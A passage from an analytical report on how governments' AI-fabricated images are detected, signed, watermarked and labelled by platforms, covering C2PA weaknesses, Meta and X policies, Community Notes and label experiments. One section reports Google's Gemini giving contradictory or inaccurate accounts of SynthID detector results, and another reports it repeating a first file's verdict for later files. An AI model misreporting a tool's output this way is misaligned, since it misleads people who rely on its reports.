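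Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own classifiers could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool them. For off-the-shelf classifiers facing leading generators, they cite precision below 70%, so over 30% of the images flagged as synthetic were real. Using AI to replace one region of a real photograph is the technique that best suits an official fabrication, and Young and colleagues say classifiers have more trouble with such images.

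When most pictures are real, even a classifier with 95% accuracy can flag more real pictures than synthetic ones. If a ministry publishes 1,000 pictures and 20 are synthetic, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the 980 real photographs, so only 28% of the flagged pictures would be synthetic. A watermark detector with one false alarm per thousand would wrongly flag about one real photograph, but it would miss every synthetic picture without a mark it could read.

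| Method | What a positive result proves | What a negative result proves | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The file has not changed since the named signer signed it | Nothing if the record is missing; some change if the hashes differ | Uploading often removes the record; the signer can leave things out |
| Watermark | Very probably, a particular company's AI made or edited part of the file | Only that the tool did not find that company's mark | Tools that add no mark, very small edits, heavy processing |
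| Classifier | The pixels resemble AI output | The pixels resemble a photograph | New generators, partial edits, deliberate evasion |

The methods work better together. A watermark can contain a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker can recover the record after a website has removed it. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, which are codes for finding near-copies in a database. The 20 that gave high confidence all depended on a valid signed record, either attached to the file or recovered through a watermark. Young and colleagues also expect that attackers with the resources of a state could defeat all three methods.

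### The White House photograph and SynthID

The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes the reporters' tests that produced contradictory watermark results on the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears. Google was then directing the public to check for the SynthID watermark by asking its chatbot, Gemini. The reporters uploaded the White House's picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and the original that Kristi Noem had posted. Gemini replied that Google AI had probably generated or modified the first two and that the third appeared to be the original photograph. The Intercept published a story based on these replies.

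A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID. It called the White House's picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the picture showed her weeping. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, the image was not made with Google AI. Google asked for the exact wording of the first question, which the reporters had not saved, and its final reply to them was "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

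The second answer is easy to dismiss because Gemini probably never ran the detector and also got the picture wrong. The first and third answers conflict, so either the first was a false alarm or the third missed a real watermark. False alarms should be rare if Google's public tool is anywhere near as strict as the setting in its research paper. But the reporters saw only a chatbot's account of the detector's output, and the chatbot may have misreported the result.

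Schenk (2026) found in *Warning* that when a user checked several files in one conversation, Gemini kept repeating the SynthID result for the first file. It therefore called real videos synthetic or synthetic ones real, depending on which came first. Google told Schenk on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault. The fault may be related to whatever went wrong in January, but it does not match The Intercept's first test, in which Gemini gave different answers for different files in one conversation.

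Noem's original still proves that the picture was altered. Without it, a White House spokesman could have quoted Google's own chatbot calling the picture authentic.

### What happens when a file reaches a platform

Most people will never run a detector, so they will know a picture is synthetic only if the platform reads the marks in the file and shows an AI label. Indicator, a publication about online deception, has tested how often platforms do this.

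For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. Andy Parsons, who oversees content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing users anything.

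Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Many of the failures came from incompatible formats. According to IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, OpenAI and Google record that an image is AI-generated in a C2PA manifest, whereas Meta records it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads only the manifests, so it recognised every image from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest reads both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. Instagram seems to read only the ordinary metadata, so it would probably not label an image that a ministry made with ChatGPT and posted with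 every mark intact.

This is fairly encouraging, because companies can fix incompatible formats if they want to. But the audits took place under favourable conditions. Indicator used generators from large companies, was not trying to deceive anyone, and chose platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. It did not test X, where the White House posted the altered arrest photograph, or Truth Social, where Trump posted the Kharg Island video.

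The evidence on X is much thinner. In February 2026, an MIT Technology Review article (reposted in an early version by the blog Cybertechmag, 2026) noted that platforms such as X can strip credentials from uploaded files. The article described only what X can do and gave no sign that the White House's file had credentials to lose. The notice that eventually appeared on the post came from users. X was also a founding member of the credentials effort but has largely abandoned it, according to Spoken Goods' *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, a machine-written summary of a podcast from The Verge. An audit like Indicator's could establish within a few weeks whether X strips credentials.

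Adobe had said that DVIDS, the Pentagon's website for official images, would display credentials to prove that pictures were authentic. The same early version of the article reported that the site showed none, but MIT Technology Review later corrected this claim, so it is not good evidence that the Pentagon withholds credentials. In any case, credentials on DVIDS help only people who look for the original there. Someone who sees a copy on another platform depends on what that platform keeps and displays.

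Viewers who suspect a picture can try to check it themselves. In August 2026, new rules in California and the European Union began to require many AI companies to offer public detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that when the publication and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies, seven did not seem to have one. Over 243 tests, only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. According to EBU, OpenAI's detector accepted images and audio but not video, so viewers could not use it directly on a clip like the one of Kharg Island.

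### Averages and choices

A label reaches the viewer only if the tool marks the item, the mark survives editing and uploading, and the platform displays it. Suppose tools mark 90% of AI-made items, 80% of those marks survive, and platforms display half of the surviving marks. Then only 36% of the items (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) reach viewers with a label, even though no single step fails more than half the time.

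These rates describe many users, most of whom pay no attention to marks. A government press office can choose which tool to use and how to export the result, so its choices determine the first two rates. The table keeps the platforms' rate at 50% and varies the publisher.

| Publisher (illustrative) | Items marked | Marks that survive | Marks displayed | Items labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, on average | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
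| A government that wants labels | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A government that avoids them | 0% | None to survive | None to display | 0% |
| A government that marks its 95 jokes but not its 5 fabrications | 95% | 100% | 50% | 47.5%, including none of the fabrications |

The government in the last row labels a larger share of its posts than the average user does, but none of its deceptive posts carry a label. A high overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how often deceptive posts are labelled. Even if platforms displayed every provenance mark, viewers would see none on these fabrications because they have no marks to display.

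Governments are not always careful to avoid watermarks. Whoever made the Patton picture used a mainstream tool, and the watermark was still there after Trump posted it. But few people would have taken the picture for a photograph, so its maker probably had little reason to hide its origin. Watermarks have an advantage over signed records here because the AI company adds them without needing the customer's cooperation. They should work best against officials who are in a hurry or did not make the picture themselves, but an office that plans a deception can use a model that leaves no mark.

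### A valid signature on a false picture

Even if every platform displayed every credential, viewers could not tell from a credential alone whether a picture is true. A credential identifies the signer and lists the edits that the signer chose to record.

The C2PA specification bases trust on the signer's identity and rules out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Young and colleagues, whose employer helped found C2PA, write that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". Wu and colleagues note that valid credentials can document how a file was made but not whether the event it shows took place.

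In the fictional example, the interior ministry added a brick to a striking nurse's hand. If the ministry's software records the edit, the credential will show that someone used AI on part of the picture. That helps anyone who opens the full record, but a short label might look the same as the one on a photograph with a retouched background. If the ministry signs a record that omits the edit, the signature is still valid, because checking software confirms only that nobody has altered the record since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that cryptographic verification "cannot reveal events that were never recorded". The ministry could also mislead viewers without AI, by signing a genuine photograph of a different nurse at a different protest and writing a false caption.

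The trust list does not help, because it only checks whether certificate authorities follow security rules. It could hardly do more, because expelling signers for lying would require C2PA to rule on what happened at a protest or in a war, and governments would pressure it to rule their way. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that national cybersecurity agencies have acknowledged in joint guidance that legitimate actors can sign misleading statements.

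Governments still have good reasons to want credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance recommending early and widespread adoption, and Arizona's Secretary of State has run a pilot. If a parliament signed all its videos, it could point out that a clip of two lawmakers calling for surrender lacked its signature. Like a verification badge, this protects a government against impostors. But viewers of the Levy Armstrong picture already knew that the White House had posted it, so they would have learned nothing new from a signature.

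A signature does make a post harder to disown. Trump disowned the picture of himself as pope, but a signed history could have shown which tool produced the file and when. It might not have named a person, since the signer is often a camera or a program, but it would have given investigators somewhere to start. This would improve accountability only if officials attached an honest record to files they may later want to disown.

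### Signed originals from other people

Supporters of credentials reasonably reply that someone other than the fabricator can sign the original image. If cameras signed every news photograph, critics would depend much less on luck, such as Noem posting the original. A photographer at the arrest would have a picture with a signed record of when and how the camera took it. When an altered version appeared, the photographer's agency could publish the original, and anyone could confirm that the file had not changed since the camera signed it.

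This reverses the burden of proof, because critics would only need to show that a different picture of the same moment had a better provenance record. They would not have to show that the government's picture was synthetic, which watermarks and classifiers often cannot do. Young and colleagues call a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. They list Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone among recent products that support the standard. Poynter reports that news organisations and human rights investigators have begun testing such methods on evidence of war crimes.

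Signed originals would have to withstand attack from a government with a strong motive to discredit them, and the C2PA standard may not be ready for that. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, shows that an attacker could replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection, which matters when a dispute depends on which picture came first. The researchers, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, also changed the location data in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a C2PA-approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

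In their most worrying example, Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. A government spokesman could use this case to dismiss any signed photograph from a similar camera. In another example, an unchanged image from the Arizona pilot passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later. C2PA's remedy for expiring certificates is a trusted timestamp, which can keep a record valid for much longer, but someone has to add it before the certificate expires.

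Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. This seems too strict for journalism. Newspapers have long published photographs with no cryptographic protection, relying on the photographer's word and the agency's reputation, and even an imperfect signature adds some assurance. The warning is fairer for courts and for tools that reduce the whole record to a green tick. Engineers can fix most of these faults, and the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard already include some of the team's suggestions.

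Even the original photograph of Levy Armstrong came from the government. If officials control access to a scene and take the only pictures, they also hold the only signed originals and can decide whether to release them. Better engineering will not fix this, because it does not give independent photographers access.

The Kharg Island video raises a different problem. It showed an attack that never happened, so no one could produce an original. The closest substitute would have been a signed photograph of the undamaged oil terminal from that night, and the people in the best position to take one worked for the Iranian government.

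## How platform rules treat government accounts

A platform can still label, demote or remove a picture that arrives without a provenance mark. The uploader may disclose that it is synthetic, users may report it, fact-checkers or volunteers may debunk it, and the company's staff may intervene. Some of the written rules for these steps favour officials, while others apply equally to everyone but have little effect on a publisher that does not need the platform's money and has no hidden identity to expose.

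### Disclosure and automatic labels

Platforms rely first on uploaders to disclose what they have fabricated. Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally. YouTube has had a similar rule since March 2024, and TikTok since 2023. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, reports in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that Meta penalises users who fail to disclose only after repeated offences, and only if the case reaches its in-house teams.

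The Board describes no exemption for officials from this disclosure duty, but a ministry that wants people to believe a fabrication will not disclose it. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) writes that platforms seem to accept that they will miss much of the AI content made elsewhere and leave disclosure to users.

Meta automatically adds its basic "AI Info" label only to still images, and only when it finds standard metadata in the file. Video and audio get the label if the uploader discloses AI use, which Meta requires for video and audio but not for still images. On Facebook, the White House would not have had to disclose that it had altered the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, and software would have labelled the image only if the metadata had survived. Trump would have had to disclose AI use in the Kharg Island video, but if he hadn't, Meta would not have labelled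 it automatically.

Meta also has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for realistic media that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. The Board mentions no exemption for politicians from these labels either, so "High Risk AI" is the Meta label best suited to an official fabrication. But only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it, after a human review, so someone at Meta has to decide to contradict a government on the company's behalf.

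### The Haifa video

User reports can bring a post to those teams' attention, but the Board's decision describes a case in which this worked badly. On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with text presenting it as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers. It belonged to a user in the Philippines, not to a government. The video received more than 700,000 views.

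Six users filed nine reports, but Meta's automated systems did not send the video to a human reviewer. A classifier queued it for fact-checkers the same day, but they did not review it because Meta flags more posts than they can handle. The news agency AFP had debunked a very similar video from TikTok, but Meta extends fact-check ratings only to identical or nearly identical copies, and the added text may have prevented a match.

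After the Board took the case, Meta said that the video did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm and did not need a label. Its policy teams thought too much time had passed for a label to be useful. In March 2026 the Board overruled Meta and said the post should have carried the "High Risk AI" label. The Board did not think removal was justified, though some members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts.

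By then the video was gone for a different reason. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for offences that included misrepresenting their identity and abusing engagement. A ministry posting under its own name would pass the identity checks that helped bring down the page. Of the remedies in this case, only the label would readily apply to a government.

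The Board noted that Israel's foreign minister had shared a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison that forensic analysts later judged likely to be AI-generated, although a real attack had taken place. It did not rule on the minister's post.

The Board made seven recommendations to Meta, none of them specific to governments. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta, in its response of 8 May, declined to write separate rules for AI-generated content. Meta said its existing crisis procedures already met a request to stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous falsehoods. It described three recommendations as partly implemented: showing Content Credentials to users, marking the output of its own AI tools, and improving detection.

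Meta is still assessing whether it can publish its penalties for non-disclosure and apply the high-risk labels much more often. More frequent labels would matter most for official fabrications. However, Mansour warns that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

A Hungarian case might have clarified when Meta should label synthetic media about politicians. In November 2025, a Facebook page about politics posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, of Péter Magyar, then the opposition leader, raging about automated campaign calls. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), 209 users reported the video. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated system left the video up.

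Meta told the Board that the video would not have merited a label because it appeared well before the April election and seemed to be a joke. It plausibly did seem like a joke, since more than 1,400 of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing. The timing is a weaker reason, because a false impression of a candidate can last the five months until an election.

The user deleted the post after a panel of the Board had begun deliberating, and in May 2026 the Board announced that it could no longer review the case. Nothing indicates that a government ran this page, but a ministry could avoid review in the same way, by leaving a fabrication up while people were sharing it and deleting it once a ruling seemed likely.

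### The exemption from fact-checking

Meta's written rules favour officials most clearly in fact-checking. Outside the United States, Meta pays independent organisations to rate posts. Meta's *How fact-checking works* explains that when a post is rated "False" or "Altered", Meta adds a notice, sharply reduces the post's distribution and stops recommending it. Accounts that repeatedly share such posts can lose the ability to advertise or earn money.

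None of this applies to posts that fact-checkers may not rate, and Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* lists politicians' speech as ineligible. Snopes (2022) quotes a memo that extends this exemption to photographs and videos clearly labelled as the work of a politician or campaign. Meta's definition of a politician at the time included office-holders, many of their cabinet appointees and political parties. It did not clearly include institutions, so fact-checkers might have been free to rate a fabricated picture on a ministry's page but not the same picture on the minister's.

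Facebook said in 2019 that it would make one exception: politicians could not share content that its fact-checkers had already debunked. This left fabrications made by a politician's own office the best protected, because no fact-checker could have rated an earlier copy. The picture of Levy Armstrong weeping seems to have been one of these.

In the United States the exemption no longer matters, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme there. It is replacing professional fact-checkers with a system modelled on X's Community Notes. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that this was part of a corporate strategy to win favour with right-wing politicians. Motive is hard to prove, but the announcement came in the month that Trump returned to office.

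### How X chooses its notes

Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write and other volunteers rate. X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system does not need to know anyone's party. It infers each rater's leaning from how that person has rated other notes, and in its basic form it fits all the ratings to one equation:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

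The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. Only what remains counts towards the note's quality.

Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have leanings of +1 and −1. Ninety raters from the first camp call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and ten from the second call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The note has 90% support, but the equation fits these ratings by giving it a leaning of 0.5 and a quality of only 0.2. If 80% of each camp finds another note helpful, that note gets a leaning of 0 and a quality of 0.5. At the original system's threshold of 0.4, X would show the second note but not the first.

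This design makes it hard for one camp to attach its opinions to the other's posts, but it also blocks accurate notes on divisive subjects. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one reach "helpful" status. It also describes evidence that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarising topics.

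Even notes that succeed can be slow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. AI systems have written notes since late 2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. They may write notes faster, but human raters still have to agree on them.

Official posts combine several features that seem to make it harder for raters to agree on notes. *Request a Note* (2025) found that raters considered notes less helpful on posts from government accounts and from authors with many followers, and that notes on political subjects also did worse. These correlations don't establish the cause. Partisan raters may be rejecting good notes about their own side, or notes on government posts may really be worse.

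Organised voting can also remove a note after it has appeared. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The corrected account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and a day later the note had lost that status. There is no evidence that a government has done this, but @WhiteHouse had 8.5 million followers on X in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Several top government X accounts have deleted posts from previous administrations* (2026).

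### What happened to the White House photograph

Community Notes worked fairly well on the altered arrest photograph. Lead Stories' *Nekima Levy Armstrong Was Not Visibly Crying When Arrested By FBI* (2026) reports that the White House posted it at 10:54 a.m. on 22 January 2026. By the next day the post carried a Community Note. According to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026), the note said the picture was "digitally altered" and that the White House had not disclosed this.

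Raters had unusually good evidence, because the original came from Trump's own homeland security secretary. A supporter of the president could accept the note without trusting a newspaper or a fact-checker. Raters would have had more trouble judging a note on the Kharg Island video, because it had no original to compare it with.

Press coverage describes no action by X, even though the picture appears to fall under the company's written ban. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits sharing deceptively altered media as authentic if the alteration changes the meaning and could cause widespread confusion on public issues or serious harm. Its examples include fabricated depictions of real people, and it makes no exception for governments. X could argue that the post caused no widespread confusion or serious harm, but Levy Armstrong's lawyer feared that the picture would prejudice jurors.

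Six years earlier, the same platform, then called Twitter, had made this kind of decision itself. *Twitter's 1st 'manipulated media' post* (Chambers, 2020) describes a clip that Dan Scavino, the White House's social media director, posted from a personal account on 7 March 2020. Joe Biden had said that Democrats could re-elect Trump only if they fought among themselves. The clip cut off the condition, so Biden seemed to endorse Trump.

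Twitter's policy on manipulated media had taken effect two days before. The company put its first "manipulated media" label on Scavino's post late the next day, after the clip had passed five million views. A technical fault hid the label from people who opened the original post. Scavino insisted the video "was NOT manipulated". Facebook also marked the clip as partly false on Scavino's and Trump's pages and reduced its distribution, under the exception for content that fact-checkers had already rated.

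Twitter's label was no quicker than a typical Community Note is now. But in 2020 the company itself publicly contradicted a White House official, whereas in 2026 X's volunteers did.

X's written penalties have also changed. Its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) still listed labels and warnings among the possible responses, while the 2025 policy lists restricted reach and suspension but no label. However, X's *California Terms of Service Report* states that merging the old policy into a broader one did not remove or change any language.

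### Loss of revenue, reach or the post itself

X's newest penalty for synthetic media is financial. On 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. X would identify offenders through Community Notes or signals such as metadata, and the videos would stay up, according to 404 Media (2026).

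If Trump had posted the Kharg Island video on X, it would have been the kind of content that Bier described. However, Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes that the policy covers only creators enrolled in the revenue programme, so the penalty would have had no effect on an account outside it. Even an enrolled government would lose only a trivial sum, and it posts war videos to intimidate an enemy or rally its supporters, not to earn money. The policy also does not cover still pictures, domestic politics or fakes made without AI. For example, 404 Media mentions that Pakistan's government once shared footage from the video game Arma 3 in a post that is still online.

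The policy may do more to deter people who publish fake war footage for money. In *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) found 11 posts with a visible note identifying undisclosed or misleading AI media about the Iran war. Those posts had more than 36 million views. Another 38 proposed notes had too few ratings to appear, on posts with 47 million views. More than half the views therefore went to posts that could not be penalized through a note. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, praised the policy, though it would not restrain her own government.

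Restricting reach could affect a government more, because a press office depends on attention. X has a written procedure for limiting the reach of officials' posts. When a prominent official's post breaks the rules, X may leave it up in the public interest but cover it with a notice readers must click through. X then limits likes and reposts and stops recommending the post. Staff escalate each case to the trust and safety team, and senior leaders make the final choice between the notice and removal.

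X therefore reviews officials' posts more carefully than those of ordinary users, and imposes a milder penalty if it decides in the official's favor. It is more likely to keep posts that add context to world events and to remove those that could directly interfere with someone's fundamental rights. Its list of examples does not include manipulated media. A false picture of a criminal defendant could plausibly justify either outcome, but the exception never applied because there was no reported finding that the White House had broken a rule.

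Meta's written policy is to remove misinformation that its expert partners consider likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. Most government fabrications would not meet that test, and even the Haifa video, which exaggerated a wartime attack on a city, did not.

If an official post breaks a rule, Meta can keep it up under its newsworthiness allowance, a written exception open to everyone. Meta says in *Our approach to newsworthy content* that it does not presume politicians' speech is newsworthy. Politicians' share of documented allowances grew from 13% (9 of 69) in the year to June 2023 to 45% (20 of 44) in the year to June 2025. The numbers are small, and nobody can tell whether Meta has become more lenient without knowing how many politicians' posts it considered.

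The allowance can also protect true records. Meta used it to leave up a video from Ukraine's defence ministry that briefly showed a charred body, but added a warning screen and restricted the video to adults.

### Badges and state-media labels

Platforms also label accounts. X gives qualifying government bodies and officials a grey badge, which confirms only the account holder's identity.

A second kind of mark identifies government and state-media accounts. As of April 2024, X's written policy was to label accounts from 21 countries, including the United States, Russia and Iran but not Hungary. The policy covered officials who speak for their country abroad, such as foreign ministers and ambassadors, and news organisations whose content a state controls. X also promised not to recommend state-controlled media, but made no such promise about government accounts. Under the written policy,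 X could therefore recommend a fabricated video from a foreign ministry but not the same video from that country's state broadcaster.

Practice has differed from the policy. In April 2023, after a dispute with the American public broadcaster NPR, Twitter removed these labels from NPR and also from Russia's RT and China's Xinhua. YouTube has shown notices under videos from government-funded broadcasters since 2018, and TikTok introduced labels for state-controlled media in 2022. Such labels tell viewers that a state is behind a channel, which they already know when a post comes from a president's account.

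Truth Social is a special case because Trump launched it through his own media company, so any moderator who labeled one of his posts would be correcting the company's founder, who is also the president. Press coverage of the Kharg Island video mentions no label or other action by the platform. In September 2026, Trump posted a photograph of Xi Jinping's arrival in the United States from which both first ladies seemed to have been removed, leaving the Trump aide Natalie Harp in the background, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*.

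The table compares the main rules and how companies have used them.

| Platform | Rule or habit | Consequence for an official account | Written rule or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fact-checkers may not rate politicians' speech | No rating, so no notice or demotion | Written; moot in the US since fact-checking ended |
| Meta | "High Risk AI" label | Could apply to an official fabrication | Written; staff rarely review posts for it |
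| Meta | Newsworthiness allowance | A post that breaks a rule can stay up | Written and open to all; politicians got 45% in 2024–25 |
| X | Ban on deceptive manipulated media | Covers governments | Written; no reported action over the arrest photograph |
| X | Public-interest exception | A notice and less reach instead of removal | Written; applies only after X finds a violation |
| X | Community Notes | Can apply, but raters find notes on government posts less helpful | Written system; the handicap appears in practice |
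| X | Loss of revenue for undisclosed AI war videos | None, unless the account earns money from X | Written |
| YouTube | Disclosure of realistic synthetic video | Depends mostly on the publisher's honesty | Written |
| TikTok | AI disclosure; since 2022, no earnings for government and politicians' accounts | Honesty matters, and there is no income to lose | Written |
| Truth Social | No reported action on the Kharg video | The post stayed up | Practice |

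### Whether platforms should correct governments

The usual argument for leniency is that citizens need to know what their leaders say. If a president posts a fabricated bombing, removing the post would hide important information about the president from voters. X makes this argument when it cites the "documentary or accountability value" of keeping an official's post. Poynter (2022) describes similar reasoning at Meta, which held that restricting political speech would leave politicians less accountable for their words.

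A related concern is who would impose the restrictions. Facebook (2019) did not think it an appropriate role for the company "to referee political debates". Platform managers are unelected and have interests of their own. X's owner, Elon Musk, worked in Trump's administration in 2025, so Trump's critics might not want X to decide what counts as a presidential lie. Trump's supporters had the same objection to Twitter in 2020.

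Facebook also argued that political speech is already heavily scrutinised in mature democracies with a free press. That is a good reason to trust voters in those countries, but Meta's exemption also applies to politicians elsewhere. Where a government controls the newspapers, an independent rating on Facebook might be one of the few corrections people see.

Community Notes may not fill the gap. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns against introducing Meta's version in some repressive countries and during some conflicts and elections. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (2026) adds that even in good conditions, the design may be a poor choice as a platform's main defence against misinformation.

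Critics of leniency point to governments' reach and authority. Unlike an obscure page, a government already has an audience when it posts something false. Pew Research Center's *Federal agency X accounts are getting far more engagement* (2026) compared 30 American government accounts and found much higher engagement in the first year of Trump's second term than in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency. Officials also have information that the public lacks, such as whether a military strike has happened, so viewers have good reason to believe them. PolitiFact, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, argued in 2022 that everyone should be eligible for fact-checking. Meta's exemption makes the false posts that people are most likely to believe among the hardest to correct.

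The accountability argument supports keeping an official's post visible, but it allows the platform to add a correction. Voters learn more about a president from a fabrication labeled as such than from one they mistake for news. Leaving a post up also does not guarantee a lasting record, because the account's owner can delete it. Pew Research Center found that several leading government accounts on X, including the State Department's, had removed posts from earlier administrations. A platform that cares about accountability would need to keep its own public archive.

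A label that leaves the post up therefore addresses most of the concern about censorship. The concern about private companies judging what is real is harder to address, because the company still has to decide what is fake, but it can keep that decision narrow. A label on the arrest photograph could have read "altered image" and linked to Noem's original, without commenting on the prosecution or the protest. A rule aimed at deception would not require labels on plainly unreal pictures, such as one of Trump conducting an orchestra.

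Leading official accounts are few and easy to list, so lack of staff is a poor excuse for not reviewing them. By contrast, the Haifa video was one of a vast number of suspect posts from unknown pages, which is why Meta could not get fact-checkers to look at it. One person would need only a few hours to review all the AI posts that the Financial Times counted on Trump's account in early 2026. X already sends rule-breaking posts by officials to its senior staff, and could send them realistic synthetic media from the same accounts within minutes of upload.

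A label's wording would need the most care when nobody can check the event itself. In the hours after Trump posted the Kharg Island video, a platform could have had good technical evidence that the video was AI-generated but no independent way to know whether the island was being bombed. Labeling the video only as AI-generated would have been correct either way, but denying that an attack had happened might have been dangerously wrong if a real one had begun.

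## Whether an AI label changes what viewers believe

A label under a government's post can correct one false impression and leave others in place. Viewers who read "altered image" under the White House's photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would know that someone had changed it. They might still believe that she had cried, think less of her, or share the picture because they enjoyed it. Researchers have measured all four outcomes. Labels are effective at making viewers aware that something is synthetic, and they modestly reduce belief in what it shows. They have less effect on how viewers judge the person shown, and the plainest labels hardly affect sharing.

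### Belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of labels. It reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, run in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

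On average, the labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A drop of 0.25 is modest and would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile.

How much a label lowered belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

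The "AI-Generated" label on its own had no clear effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI ("Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False") reduced that willingness. This is a problem for platforms because several large companies use labels similar to the plain AI one, as Wittenberg and colleagues note. A press office that mainly wants attention would lose little if its post carried such a label.

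Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found a similar effect on belief in Germany. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six of the posts contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, and the two label groups saw labels on three of those. When asked whether the events shown had really happened, participants who saw labelled images rated them 0.27 standard deviations lower than those who saw the same images without labels.

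These experiments could not show whether labels help people think more carefully or just make them suspicious of anything labeled. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants saw 24 posts, divided equally among true claims with real photographs, true claims with AI images, false claims with real photographs and false claims with AI images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

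Labels helped slightly with the posts they are meant for, which are false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The groups with labels were also more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI images and to accept false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference barely reached statistical significance.

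Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it only describes how someone made the picture. Participants still liked the labels, and about three-quarters wanted them on real platforms. The survey may understate the benefit of labels, because the researchers had told participants that their task was to identify false claims. People scrolling through a feed are less suspicious, so a label might change more minds there if they notice it.

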